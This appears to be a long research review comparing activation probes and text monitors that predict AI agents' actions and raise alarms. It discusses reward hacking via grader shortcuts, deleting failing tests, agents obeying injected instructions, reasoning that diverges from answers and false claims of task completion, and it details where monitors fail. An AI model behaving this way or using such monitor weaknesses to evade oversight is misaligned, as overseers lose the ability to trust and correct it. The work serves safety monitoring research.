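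With 15 cases, a score of 80 per cent is compatible with a true accuracy between about 52 and 96 per cent. The paper also reports F1 scores, which depend on how many positive cases a probe misses and how many negative cases it labels positive. The captions of the two ScienceWorld tables appear to be swapped. If so, the F1 scores imply that between 73 and 93 per cent of the unseen cases at step 7 had the same label, so the probe may have done no better than guessing that label every time.

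The labelling also makes the test easier, because steps that could plausibly belong to either group get no label and the probes are tested only on the clear cases. A supervisor would need predictions for the unclear steps too.

The perfect scores at step 2 probably reflect the task more than the agent's progress, and the probe may only be distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones. In ScienceWorld, the agent's first step is just to reply "OK" to its instructions, so at step 2 it has hardly begun.

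The table does not measure how far ahead the probes can predict. The end of the task is closer at step 7 than at step 2, so the outcome should be easier to predict. If accuracy really falls at later steps, one likely reason is that the agent has already finished the easy tasks, and the remaining ones are longer and less certain.

The probes predict whether the agent will succeed, but they don't identify its next action, because a failing agent could go wrong in several ways. Steering provides little evidence that the success direction controls behaviour. Adding that direction once, at step 3, raised the agent's accuracy in ScienceWorld by 1.1 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent from running the agent several times and keeping the best attempt. The steering result is preliminary and has no comparison with a random direction.

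### Why prediction weakens with distance

Some later actions depend on information the agent doesn't have yet. Before the kettle agent opens B's page, its hidden state can't reveal a capacity listed only on that page. If half of such kettles are too small, and the agent goes back from those and buys the others, no probe on the results page can predict the action after the click with more than 50% accuracy. Aghzal and colleagues add that the environment can vary. A web agent may carry out the same internal computation before and after a site update and get different results.

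A probe's small errors also add up. If it has a 90 per cent chance of predicting each action correctly, given that it got the previous ones right, it has a 59 per cent chance of getting five in a row right (0.9⁵) and a 35 per cent chance of getting ten (0.9¹⁰). The agent's own mistakes compound too. Aghzal and colleagues describe an agent that has to find a footballer's statistics on espn.com but opens Wikipedia instead. Its next few actions may all be sensible for Wikipedia, and the failure may only show several steps later.

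The model also computes a new state at every step. Arghal and colleagues' agent is the clearest case, because each prompt contains only the current grid, so the agent can't store a plan and follow it. A decoder that predicts five moves from the first state is predicting what the model will compute anew each time. If an agent keeps its transcript, a plan could persist in the hidden states of earlier tokens, which the model can still use. But new observations compete with that plan, and Sobotka and colleagues found that belief updates drift over many rounds, which suggests that models use their history less well as it grows.

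In Blocksworld and the grid, the model is given no new information after the first prompt, but prediction still weakens for later moves. Either chance decides some of those moves as the model samples its words, or the model hasn't worked them out yet, so a probe can't find them. The counting task supports the second explanation, as does a pilot experiment in which Arghal and colleagues hid the cells that the agent hadn't yet come near. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps needlessly and walked towards known dead ends, as did the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking. Their written reasoning dealt almost entirely with the next step.

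### What a test on long real tasks would need

The agents in these studies mostly finish within about ten steps. A test on real work would need tasks that take dozens of steps, such as fixing a bug in a large program. At each step, researchers would save the hidden state and use it to predict the final outcome and the action one, two, five and ten steps later. They would report accuracy by the number of steps ahead, and separately by the number of steps already taken, because the table above shows how the two can be confused.

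They would also need to rerun the agent from the same point, as in the experiments with malicious instructions, which here requires frozen copies of the websites or files. If the third action after that point is the same in 12 of 20 restarts, no single prediction can be right in more than 60 per cent of them. A probe that is right 55 per cent of the time would then be close to the best possible.

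The test should compare the probe with a classifier that reads the same transcript, and with simple rules such as repeating the last action or predicting from the task alone. The test tasks should come from websites or programs that weren't in the probe's training data. Late steps also need enough cases. Measuring an accuracy of 75 per cent with a standard error of 3 points takes about 200 independent cases at each horizon, including cases whose outcome is uncertain.

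To show that the state contains a plan, the researchers would have to change the state and then let the agent continue without further changes. They could replace the part of the kettle agent's state that predicts the purchase of A with the matching part from a run that ends with the purchase of a third kettle, C. If the state contains a plan by Hanna and Ameisen's standard, the agent should then buy C several steps later and, in the steps between, do what buying C requires, such as opening the second page of results if C is listed there.

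## Whether a monitor learns more from activations or from written reasoning

A probe on a long task has to compete with someone who reads the same transcript, and in principle a good enough reader can always match it. Let O be everything the model has received at some moment, A its activations, and Y what the agent does later. The model computes A from O with fixed weights, so A = f(O). Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, expresses the limit as

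I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much an observer who already knows O can learn about Y from A. The result holds because any rule h that predicts Y from A can also predict it from O, since h(A) = h(f(O)). A reader with the weights, the exact text and unlimited computing power could run the model and apply the probe to its activations.

The limit doesn't apply to a reader who sees less than the model did. If the kettle agent's supervisor sees only a log of clicks or a summary of the reasoning, the activations may hold information that the supervisor lacks.

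Written reasoning can also add something that early activations can't. The model picks its words partly by chance, so the text shows which of several possible lines of thought it took. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) measures this as

δ = α_CoT − α_prompt

where α_CoT is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees the prompt and the reasoning, and α_prompt is that of the best monitor that sees only the prompt. Suppose the kettle agent clicks B in 60 of 100 reruns from the same page and A in the other 40, and its reasoning always names the product it then clicks. The best prompt-only monitor is right 60 per cent of the time and the best reader is always right, so δ is 0.4. A probe on the state before the reasoning can't do better than 60 per cent either. A probe at the end of the reasoning can, because the model has computed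 that state from the reasoning as well.

Real monitors extract less from a transcript than an ideal reader would. If the results page lists forty kettles, the agent may already have computed which ones fit the instruction, while a small text classifier would have to learn to do this from examples. A larger language model could do it, but it would have to process the whole transcript at every step. By contrast, the agent already produces activations as it runs. Gao found that saving one layer's activations in a 7B agent caused no measurable delay for a single request and a 0.067 per cent delay when eight requests ran together. These figures exclude the probe itself, but a linear probe adds little computation because it is only a weighted sum.

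### Rebuilding the state from the transcript

The limit suggests that a supervisor who has the weights and a log needs nothing from the live run. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested how close this is to being true in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They gave four Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models, with 12 to 32 billion parameters, stories in which people ask whether they have behaved wrongly. Each prompt included a hint about the answer the user preferred. The models had to answer with one of two tokens, without reasoning first. The researchers kept the cases where the model gave the hinted answer. The monitor then had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

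Their monitor is the same model with a small set of extra trained weights, called a LoRA adapter, which they switch on only after the exchange has ended. The adapted model can draw on everything the original model computed. They then trained further monitors on altered versions of each exchange:

- *Paraphrased*: another model lightly rewords the prompt.
- *Serialised*: the text stays the same, but the whole exchange appears inside a single user message.
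- *System prompted*: the exchange stays the same, but an added instruction tells the model that it is seeing a replay.

All the monitors had to predict what the model did in the original run. With the original computations, the AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.98, depending on the model. The serialised and system-prompted versions gave 0.95 to 0.97, and the paraphrased version gave 0.87 to 0.91. For every model, the original computations gave a higher AUROC than the best of the three alternatives, but by no more than 0.014. They also gave better predictions on a second task, where the model decides whether to accept a code change whose accompanying notes contain an injected instruction to accept it.

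So monitors do slightly better with the model's original computations than with a reconstruction of them, and the advantage is greatest when the decision is close. In some cases, the answer the model gave without the hint changed when the researchers reworded the question. All the monitors did worse on these cases, but those with the original computations kept the highest average score for all four models, often by a wider margin. A simpler monitor, which used only the difference in log-probability between the two answers, did well overall, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96, but scored up to 0.275 lower on these cases than on the rest.

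Even the monitors with altered transcripts used the target model's own computations, so these results don't show that a separate reader would do as well as a probe. Oldfield and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026, by Li and colleagues and by Karvonen and colleagues, in which predictors with access to activations didn't consistently beat ones that read only text.

They also found an exception to the limit. When they added a random vector to the hidden state or subtracted it, a trained monitor could tell which they had done, even though the text didn't show it. This was possible because the activations no longer depended on the text alone. The exception could matter to a supervisor who suspects that someone has tampered with a running model, but it doesn't arise in an ordinary run.

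### Whether a tool is needed, and how risky it is

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) built a monitor for agents that call tools. They took recorded trajectories from an NVIDIA dataset, cut each one off just before a step's output, and ran GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B on the resulting text. They averaged each model's hidden states over the last 32 tokens and used a sparse autoencoder to turn the averages into a small number of active features. Two linear probes use these features to make predictions. The *tool-need* probe predicts whether the step requires a tool. For steps that do, the *tool-risk* probe predicts whether the tool is low, medium or high risk.

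The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out trajectories. The first column of figures is the accuracy a monitor would get by always giving the most common label, calculated from the paper's counts. The last column is for probes on the raw hidden states, which the researchers tested on a slightly different set of steps.

| Target and model | Most common label | Sparse features | Raw hidden states |
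|---|---|---|---|
| Tool need, GPT-OSS 20B | 51.5 | 75.3 | 81.8 |
| Tool need, Gemma 3 27B | 50.9 | 71.4 | 81.0 |
| Tool risk, GPT-OSS 20B | 88.8 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
| Tool risk, Gemma 3 27B | 86.7 | 88.5 | 96.3 |

The tool-need probes clearly learn something. The risk probes with sparse features beat a monitor that always answers "low risk" by less than two percentage points, but they are more useful than that margin suggests. That monitor never finds a high-risk call, while the GPT-OSS probe identified 49 of 69 and the Gemma probe 61 of 89. Both probes did much worse on medium-risk calls, where the GPT-OSS probe identified 24 of 42 and the Gemma probe 21 of 45.

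Raw hidden states gave better predictions than sparse features on every measure. Tatsat and Shater accept this and prefer sparse features because an auditor can inspect them. For example, the strongest risk features in Gemma have labels such as "usernames, passwords, authentication". But judging by these labels, a monitor could probably detect much of the risk from the words in the conversation. The researchers assigned risk levels by keywords in the tools' names, and the high-risk group includes tools for logging in and changing passwords. A classifier that checked the request for the word "password" might do nearly as well, but the paper doesn't include one.

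The probes also don't predict what the model will do. Their labels come from the actions recorded in the dataset, not from those of GPT-OSS or Gemma. When GPT-OSS acted on held-out trajectories, it failed to call a tool on 34.2 per cent of the steps that required one. The probe flagged about 258 of these 343 failures (75 per cent) as needing a tool, but in the main test it had flagged 74 per cent of all steps that required one (760 of 1,027). It apparently flags these steps at about the same rate whether or not the agent is about to make a mistake. A supervisor could still compare the probe's output with the agent's planned action, but a good text classifier could serve the same purpose.

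Tatsat and Shater then applied the tool-need probes to BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, without retraining them. The GPT-OSS probe matched the benchmark's labels on 87.7 per cent of steps and the Gemma probe on 77.7 per cent. The agents' reported error rates imply that about 88 per cent of these steps required a tool. A monitor that always answered "tool needed" would have been about as accurate as the GPT-OSS probe and more accurate than the Gemma probe.

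### Activation, entropy and context

In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) used the agent's later actions as labels. They studied *reward hacking*, where a system earns its reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Their environment was a version of the household game ALFWorld with added shortcuts, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming an unfinished task is complete. They fine-tuned Qwen models on harmless examples, reward-hacking examples, or one of three mixtures of the two.

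The monitor combines three kinds of information about a step. The first is an activation score between 0 and 1 for each token of the reasoning, from a classifier that had learned to tell the harmless model's activations from the reward-hacking model's. The second is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

which is higher when the model is less certain. If two words are equally likely, H is 0.69. If one has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, H is 0.33. The third is the context, which includes the step number, the previous action, the amount of reasoning allowed and whether a shortcut is available. A logistic regression uses these to predict whether the action at the following step will be risky.

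The researchers used two definitions of risk. A *bad action* is any invalid or counterproductive step, which covers 53 per cent of the 7,322 steps. An *exploit* is the use of a shortcut, which covers 2.5 per cent. The table shows the AUROC, the AUPRC gain and the share of risky steps caught. The AUPRC gain is the area under the precision-recall curve minus the area a random ranking would achieve. The last column shows the share of all risky steps that the monitor would catch by flagging the 20 per cent of steps it ranks as most dangerous, so a random ranking would score 0.20.

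| Risk | Information used | AUROC | AUPRC gain | Risky steps found in top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad action | activation | 0.565 | 0.020 | 0.197 |
| Bad action | entropy | 0.601 | 0.102 | 0.257 |
| Bad action | activation, entropy and context | 0.667 | 0.164 | 0.306 |
| Exploit | activation | 0.769 | 0.109 | 0.679 |
| Exploit | activation and entropy | 0.744 | 0.131 | 0.614 |
| Exploit | activation, entropy and context | 0.756 | 0.111 | 0.603 |

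The activation score alone is nearly useless for predicting bad actions, which isn't surprising because an action like walking into the wrong room has little to do with reward hacking. Entropy helps somewhat, and the full combination does best. The paper shows results for context alone only in a chart, so readers can't tell from its table how much of the combination's further gain would remain without the internal signals.

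For exploits, Wilhelm and Kao conclude that activation is useful but incomplete. Their table supports this only on AUPRC gain, where adding entropy to the activation score helps. On the other two measures, the activation score does best alone.

Even that score may depend more on which model is running than on the risk of the step. The monitor's data pool all five versions of Qwen, and one of the mixtures committed most of the exploits. The paper gives that model's exploit rate as 45.0 per cent, but this seems to count each choice of the easy grader twice, because the total of 184 exploits fits a rate of 22.5 per cent. At the lower rate, about 137 of the 184 exploits came from a model that took only 609 of the steps. A monitor that only recognised this model would have an AUROC of about 0.84, higher than any in the table. A supervisor normally knows which model is running, so it matters more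 whether the score separates risky steps from safe ones within a single model. For that mixture, the activation score alone gave the best AUROC on exploits, 0.834, but this is the highest result from several combinations of features and reasoning lengths, and it is based on 39 exploits.

A high activation score isn't a reliable warning of reward hacking. The model trained only on reward hacking had the highest average, 0.966, but used a shortcut on about 1 per cent of steps. The mixture with the most exploits averaged 0.894. Wilhelm and Kao infer that the activation reflects a tendency, and that the situation determines whether the agent acts on it.

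### Activations against the visible history

Gao ran the comparison that both of these studies lack, between activations and a capable reader of the text before the agent acts. The four settings are:

- *Models Under Pressure*: whether a user's message describes a high-stakes situation.
- *LASR*: whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, predicted before it writes anything.
- *AgentDojo*: whether an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B will carry out a malicious instruction that it has just received in a tool's output.
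- *ST-WebAgentBench*: whether a web agent that works with customer-management software will fail its task.

In the first setting, the text monitor uses only features of the wording. In the other settings, it also uses forecasts from a 14B model that reads the same history. The table gives the AUROC.

| Setting | Text | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 0.940 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
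| LASR | 0.899 | 0.934 | 0.935 |
| AgentDojo | 0.786 | 0.803 | 0.799 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.871 |

Activations score slightly higher in every row, but Gao finds a reliable gain only in the first two settings, which don't involve agents. In ST-WebAgentBench, adding activations to the text raised the AUROC by 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.06. In AgentDojo, the combination scored slightly lower than text alone on the fitting data (0.888 against 0.902), and the test contained only 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the injected instruction. Tests of this size could easily fail to detect an effect of a few hundredths.

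In the LASR study, Llama's activations predicted its refusals better than the wording of the request combined with forecasts from a larger 14B model. One possible explanation is that models differ in what they refuse, and the 14B model lacks information about Llama's pattern of refusals. A text classifier could learn that pattern if it were trained on enough of Llama's refusals.

### What a reader gains from the reasoning

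In AgentDojo, Gao's monitors make their prediction before the agent writes its next response, so they can't use any reasoning in it. Other research suggests that this reasoning would help. According to *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that monitors of programming agents detected reward hacking better when they had the agents' reasoning than when they had only the actions and outputs. An action is often ambiguous, and the reasoning may show why the agent took it. For example, an agent may delete a failing test because the test is obsolete or to leave only passing tests, and the edit looks the same in either case.

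OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends this comparison to a range of agent tasks, using monitors that see only actions as the baseline. It treats monitorability as depending on both the model and the monitor, since some monitors may understand reasoning that others can't. Some of its tests change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. Oldfield and colleagues adapted this type of test for activations. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites the OpenAI paper as part of the evidence that access to reasoning often improves monitoring substantially.

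*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that monitors do much worse when they see only the model's final answer. It studied models that pass their hidden states through the same layers several times, using questions whose prompts contained a cue. In several examples, the answer became shorter with more passes and stopped mentioning the cue, even though the prompt asked for a brief explanation, while the reasoning still connected the cue to the answer. The authors chose these examples by hand, so they illustrate how a monitor can lose evidence but not how often this happens.

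Developers have reasons to use both signals. Oldfield and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes detecting prompt injections from activations. They also cite earlier Anthropic work on safety classifiers that use less compute by reusing what the main model has already computed. Anwar and colleagues have collected cases from frontier systems in which the visible reasoning does not match the answer or action that follows.

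### Both signals at the same point

Anwar and colleagues also compared a probe with language models given the same text. They gave harmful requests from three safety benchmarks to a 7B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, cut off its reasoning at various points, and then let it continue to see whether its response would be safe. Two language models predicted this from the request and the reasoning so far, while a linear probe used the hidden state at the last token of that text. The table gives balanced accuracy as a percentage. This measure weights safe and unsafe responses equally, so guessing scores 50.

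| Benchmark | GPT-4.1-nano reads the text | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reads the text | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 60.5 | 63.8 | 71.4 |
| StrongREJECT | 64.1 | 68.1 | 74.1 |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3 | 64.5 | 68.5 |

The probe beats the better reader by 4.0 to 7.6 percentage points. Part of this lead may come from training, since the probe is trained on labelled examples of this particular model's behaviour, whereas the reader is a language model that receives only instructions. After Anwar and colleagues trained the 7B model to write reasoning that was more informative about its output, both readers improved on all three benchmarks without being changed themselves. The probe also improved on all three, but its lead shrank to between 3.7 and 5.6 points. Training pressure can also make reasoning less informative, and a probe's signal may be just as vulnerable.

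Whether a monitor learns more from activations than from written reasoning can depend on how it reads the activations. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to predict whether seven reasoning models would give harmful responses. Three language models that judged the written reasoning had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.88. Probes trained on the models' own responses reached 0.93 to 0.97 when they combined the hidden states of many tokens. With the same training data, probes that read only the last token ranged from 0.71 to 0.93 and beat the best judge for only five of the seven models. Single-token readings were unstable, changing by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next.

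Activations would be most valuable where the text is misleading. In 3 to 12 per cent of cases, depending on the model and dataset, the reasoning and the response differed in harmfulness. Even the combined probes caught only about 40 per cent of the harmful responses that followed safe-looking reasoning, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The high overall scores therefore come mostly from cases where a careful reader might also predict the harm from the reasoning.

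Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, made the comparison fairer by training some of their text monitors on the same labels as the probe. They fine-tuned versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to rely on hints that contained the correct answer. The monitors had to detect when a hint had changed the answer. A probe on the answer's tokens was the most consistent monitor across tasks, but text monitors could match it on maths problems. If a model's written calculation comes to 50 and it then answers 60, a text monitor can detect that the answer came from somewhere else. The text monitors did worse on common-sense questions, where many explanations can support the same answer, so a model that has followed a hint can still write reasoning that fits.

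Activations and written reasoning also overlap more as the model writes. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) used probes to predict whether a 7B model's response would be safe. The probes' F1 score rose steadily from 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 by the end. The probes improve because they also draw on the reasoning, through the activations the model computes from it.

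### The comparison that is missing

These direct comparisons all use single questions or requests. The agent studies by Tatsat and Shater, Wilhelm and Kao, and Gao measure activations, but none also monitors the written reasoning at the same step, and a test of both signals in the same agent still seems to be missing. The results on single questions may not carry over to agents, because an agent's history grows with every step, and a reader has to find the relevant parts while the model has already processed them. But an agent that has to work out its next action in writing may put more of the decision into the text than a model that only has to choose whether to refuse.

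For the kettle agent, researchers would save the text and hidden states twice in each step, once before the reasoning starts and once just before the next click appears in it. They would label each step with the action the agent then took. Using the same examples, they would train one monitor on the text, one on the hidden states and one on both, then repeat this with larger text monitors and more examples. If the hidden states only make it easier to predict what could be worked out from the text, the hidden-state monitor's lead should shrink as the text monitor improves. If the lead doesn't shrink, the model is probably computing something that the text monitor can't easily reproduce.

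Korbak and colleagues also suggest checking whether methods that examine the model's internals highlight the same words a monitor relies on. If the monitor points to a sentence about price, but the hidden states at that sentence have no effect on the agent's click, the monitor may have predicted the click correctly for the wrong reason.

The test would need many steps on which the agent's action doesn't match its written reasoning, because that is where the two monitors should differ. If these steps were as common as the mismatches that Chrabąszcz and colleagues found, collecting 200 of them would require running the agent for about 1,700 to 6,700 steps.

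## Turning a prediction into an alarm

The monitors compared so far give each case a score. To turn scores into alarms, a supervisor must also choose a threshold, and a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable one. Suppose 8 per cent of an agent's safe runs score higher than every unsafe run, and the other 92 per cent score lower than every unsafe run. A random unsafe run then outranks a random safe one 92 per cent of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. But any threshold low enough to catch an unsafe run also raises an alarm on at least 8 per cent of the safe ones. A supervisor who can tolerate false alarms on only 5 per cent of safe runs therefore can't use this monitor to catch any unsafe runs.

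### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

Gao measured the monitors' detection rates at fixed false-alarm rates in the four settings from the previous section. The monitors are meant to detect high-stakes messages in Models Under Pressure, refusals in LASR, obeyed malicious instructions in AgentDojo and failed tasks in ST-WebAgentBench. In ST-WebAgentBench, the monitors make a new prediction before each browser action.

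Gao set the thresholds on separate data, aiming to keep false alarms below 5 or 10 per cent, and did not change them for the test. The table shows each monitor's false-alarm rate in the test and the share of target cases (such as refusals or obeyed instructions) it caught, both in per cent.

| Setting and monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% setting | Caught, 5% setting | False alarms, 10% setting | Caught, 10% setting |
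|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, text | 0.940 | 0.3 | 37.8 | 5.0 | 66.6 |
| Models Under Pressure, text and activations | 0.957 | 0.7 | 64.2 | 2.3 | 74.2 |
| LASR, text | 0.899 | 4.7 | 61.3 | 11.8 | 74.1 |
| LASR, text and activations | 0.935 | 2.4 | 71.9 | 9.1 | 78.2 |
| AgentDojo, text | 0.786 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 20.0 | 57.9 |
| AgentDojo, last-token activations | 0.803 | 0 | 5.3 | 18.7 | 52.6 |
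| AgentDojo, text and activations | 0.799 | 0 | 2.6 | 20.0 | 57.9 |
| AgentDojo, averaged activations | 0.922 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.5 |

ST-WebAgentBench is missing because it had too little data to set a threshold. Gao had required a detection rate of at least 80 per cent at both settings, but no monitor reached that rate at either one.

The 64.2 per cent for Models Under Pressure probably understates how much that monitor could detect. Gao had only 69 safe messages for calibration and had to set a cautious threshold, so the false-alarm rate was 0.7 per cent, far below the permitted 5. Scarce data mattered less in LASR, where Gao had 372 safe requests. With a less cautious threshold there, the activation monitor alone would have detected 74.8 per cent instead of 71.9.

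The AgentDojo monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 target cases at the 5 per cent setting. It raised no false alarms either, so its threshold was higher than every score in the test. Its AUROC was calculated over single attempts rather than whole cases, unlike the others in the table. At the 10 per cent setting, the other three AgentDojo monitors each raised false alarms on 14 or 15 of 75 safe cases, about twice as many as intended.

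The monitor with the higher AUROC can even be the worse alarm. When Gao trained a LASR probe specifically for low false-alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its detection rate at the 10 per cent setting rose from 77.8 to 81.1 per cent, with fewer false alarms. This result is only suggestive, because Gao had already seen the test data and a version aimed at the 5 per cent setting cut detection from 71.9 to 57.4 per cent.

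### How many alarms are false

When unsafe runs are rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks, of which 1 per cent are unsafe, and the monitor catches 70 per cent of unsafe tasks with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent:

true alarms = 0.70 × 10 = 7

false alarms = 0.05 × 990 = 49.5

Only about one alarm in eight is true. This may still be worthwhile if a person reviews the alarms, since reviewing 57 alarms finds seven of the ten unsafe tasks. If the alarm stops the task automatically, it interrupts about seven safe tasks for every unsafe one. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.7 per cent.

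*StepShield* (2026) does the same calculation for monitors of rogue agents, where 8.1 per cent of trajectories are rogue. A language-model judge that detects 95.4 per cent of rogue trajectories and flags 5.6 per cent of safe ones is right in about 60 per cent of its alarms. If only 1 per cent of trajectories were rogue, it would be right in 15 per cent. A pattern-matching monitor catches 86 per cent of rogue trajectories but also flags 78 per cent of safe ones, so only 8.9 per cent of its alarms are correct, hardly better than picking trajectories at random.

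*PreAct-Bench* (2026) calls a monitor informative only if it misses at most 25 per cent of unethical cases and at least 70 per cent of its alarms would be correct when 8 per cent of cases are unethical. A monitor that misses exactly 25 per cent can meet the second condition only if it raises false alarms on at most 2.8 per cent of the other cases. The 8 per cent figure is based on the share of user requests that are malicious, which the paper describes as only a rough proxy for how often models misbehave.

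These calculations count one decision per task, but many monitors check an agent at every step. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.401

In the example above, that would mean false alarms on about 397 of the 990 safe tasks. Successive scores in one run usually resemble each other, so the real figure is probably lower. Without independence, the share of safe tasks with a false alarm could be anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent. Gao argues that researchers can't calculate this share from the false-alarm rate per step, so they have to measure it over whole tasks.

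The number of alarms people can review often limits how many a monitor can raise. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues for starting from this capacity and cites a study by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) in which reviewers could examine only 2 per cent of runs. Some monitors can't meet such a limit. For example, if a monitor scores runs from 1 to 10 and gives 3 per cent of harmless runs a 10, even its strictest threshold raises too many alarms for a 2 per cent limit. The paper also warns against comparing monitors by F1, because that score depends on how common misuse is, and misuse is far more common in benchmarks than in real traffic.

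### How much data a threshold needs

A simple way to set a threshold is to score some safe runs and raise an alarm only on scores above the highest of them. The danger is that the sample happens to contain no high-scoring safe runs. If more than 5 per cent of all safe runs score above the threshold, the chance that n independent runs all stayed below it is less than 0.95ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that this hasn't happened, one needs

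0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

That requires at least 59 independent safe runs. The same formula gives 29 runs for a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent and 299 for 1 per cent.

With more safe runs, the monitor can use a lower threshold and catch more unsafe runs. For a 5 per cent limit on false alarms, Gao could set the threshold at the second-highest of 100 safe scores in AgentDojo and the twelfth-highest of 372 in LASR. ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent safe task templates for calibration, too few for even a 10 per cent limit. Gao therefore kept the monitor silent there and didn't count its lack of false alarms as a success. More steps or runs from the same templates would not have helped, because they would not have been independent.

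The guarantee also assumes that future runs resemble the calibration runs. In AgentDojo, the calibration data implied with 95 per cent confidence that the activation monitor's false-alarm rate at the 10 per cent setting was at most 8.9 per cent, but the rate in the test was 18.7 per cent. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a result at least this bad would have had a 0.17 per cent chance of occurring. Gao concludes that the two sets differ. Another possible reason for the high rate is that AgentDojo combines each user task with several malicious instructions, so many of the 100 safe calibration cases may share a task. That would make the guarantee weaker than it looks.

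An average rate can also hide problems in one environment. At the 5 per cent setting, all the attacks that the AgentDojo monitors caught were in tasks that used the messaging service Slack. Both of the text monitor's false alarms were in Slack tasks too, so its false-alarm rate was 14.3 per cent there, compared with 2.7 per cent overall.

### How far the AgentDojo result goes

The AgentDojo test had 38 target cases, two fewer than the minimum Gao set in advance, so Gao labels the test's support insufficient. With so few cases, the detection rates are imprecise. Detecting two out of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 0.6 to 17.7 per cent.

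Gao's method of counting cases matters more. The agent attempted each case ten times, and Gao treated the ten attempts as one unit. A false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the monitor, and an alarm on any unsafe attempt counted as a detection. Of the 82 cases, 31 had both safe and unsafe attempts, so they were scored for both false alarms and detections. This method suits a system that retries a task many times, but most agents attempt a task once, and a real controller might stop everything at the first alarm.

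When Gao used only the first attempt at each case and recalibrated, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe attempts at the 5 per cent setting, and the combined monitor caught 2. At the 10 per cent setting, the text monitor's detection rate ranged from 4.8 to 94.4 per cent, depending on which of the ten attempts Gao used. The result of none out of 38 is therefore a real failure of one alarm policy, but it is weak evidence of how the same probe would do on single attempts.

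All the AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench activations come from one layer of one 7B model, and AgentDojo covers a single type of attack. The other two analyses are retrospective, because researchers had already inspected earlier results on those benchmarks.

### What an operator has to decide

Gao proposes that anyone who claims to have a working alarm should fix a set of choices before testing it. For example, an operator might want an alarm before the kettle agent buys something that breaks its instructions:

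- *Target*: the alarm should predict a purchase that breaks the instructions. Predicting that the run will fail for any reason is a different task.
- *Moment of reading*: the monitor has to read the state before the agent clicks "buy". A later reading might be more accurate, but the money would be gone.
- *Unit*: the operator could count alarms per click, per shopping task or per customer. If a false alarm interrupts a whole task, tasks are the right unit.
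- *Comparison monitor*: a text monitor should see everything the agent has seen by the same moment. A rule that compares the price with $40 might already be enough.
- *Calibration data*: the threshold should come from safe tasks that played no part in training or testing the monitor, on sites like those the agent will visit.
- *Cost*: this includes computing, reviewers' time and good purchases that the alarm prevents.

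Gao also asks researchers to state what the comparison monitor can see and which cases they treat as the same, since those cases must not be split between training and test data.

It is easy to compare an activation probe with a poorly chosen monitor. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that wrongly report that they have finished a task. With the same number of human reviews, its detectors found four to eight times as many of these false reports as the best language-model judge did. A probe that beats such a judge may therefore have beaten a weak baseline.

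### Whether the warning comes in time

An alarm also has to come early enough to be useful. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that reads only the log of an agent's steps, not its activations. A small neural network, trained to predict whether the run will end in failure within the next three steps, updates a risk score after each step. Any alert during a successful run is a false alarm, so false alarms are counted per run, as Gao recommends.

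The table shows results with thresholds set so that at most 10 per cent of successful runs trigger a false alarm. An alert counts as early if it comes more than three steps before the run ends. Random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.36 on WebArena and 0.07 to 0.09 on the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | AUPRC | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failed runs with an early alert |
|---|---|---|---|
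| WebArena (web browsing) | 0.900 | 7.9% | 0.7% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 0.696 | 8.9% | 19.2% |
| SkillsBench (programming) | 0.533 | 10.5% | 3.9% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 0.557 | 10.1% | 17.8% |

The monitor ranks steps best on WebArena, yet it gives almost no early warnings there. Even counting late alerts, it flagged only 28.7 per cent of failed WebArena runs, compared with 96.5 per cent on TerminalBench. When it raised an alert on WebArena, it was right 97.4 per cent of the time, but about 92 per cent of all WebArena runs fail.

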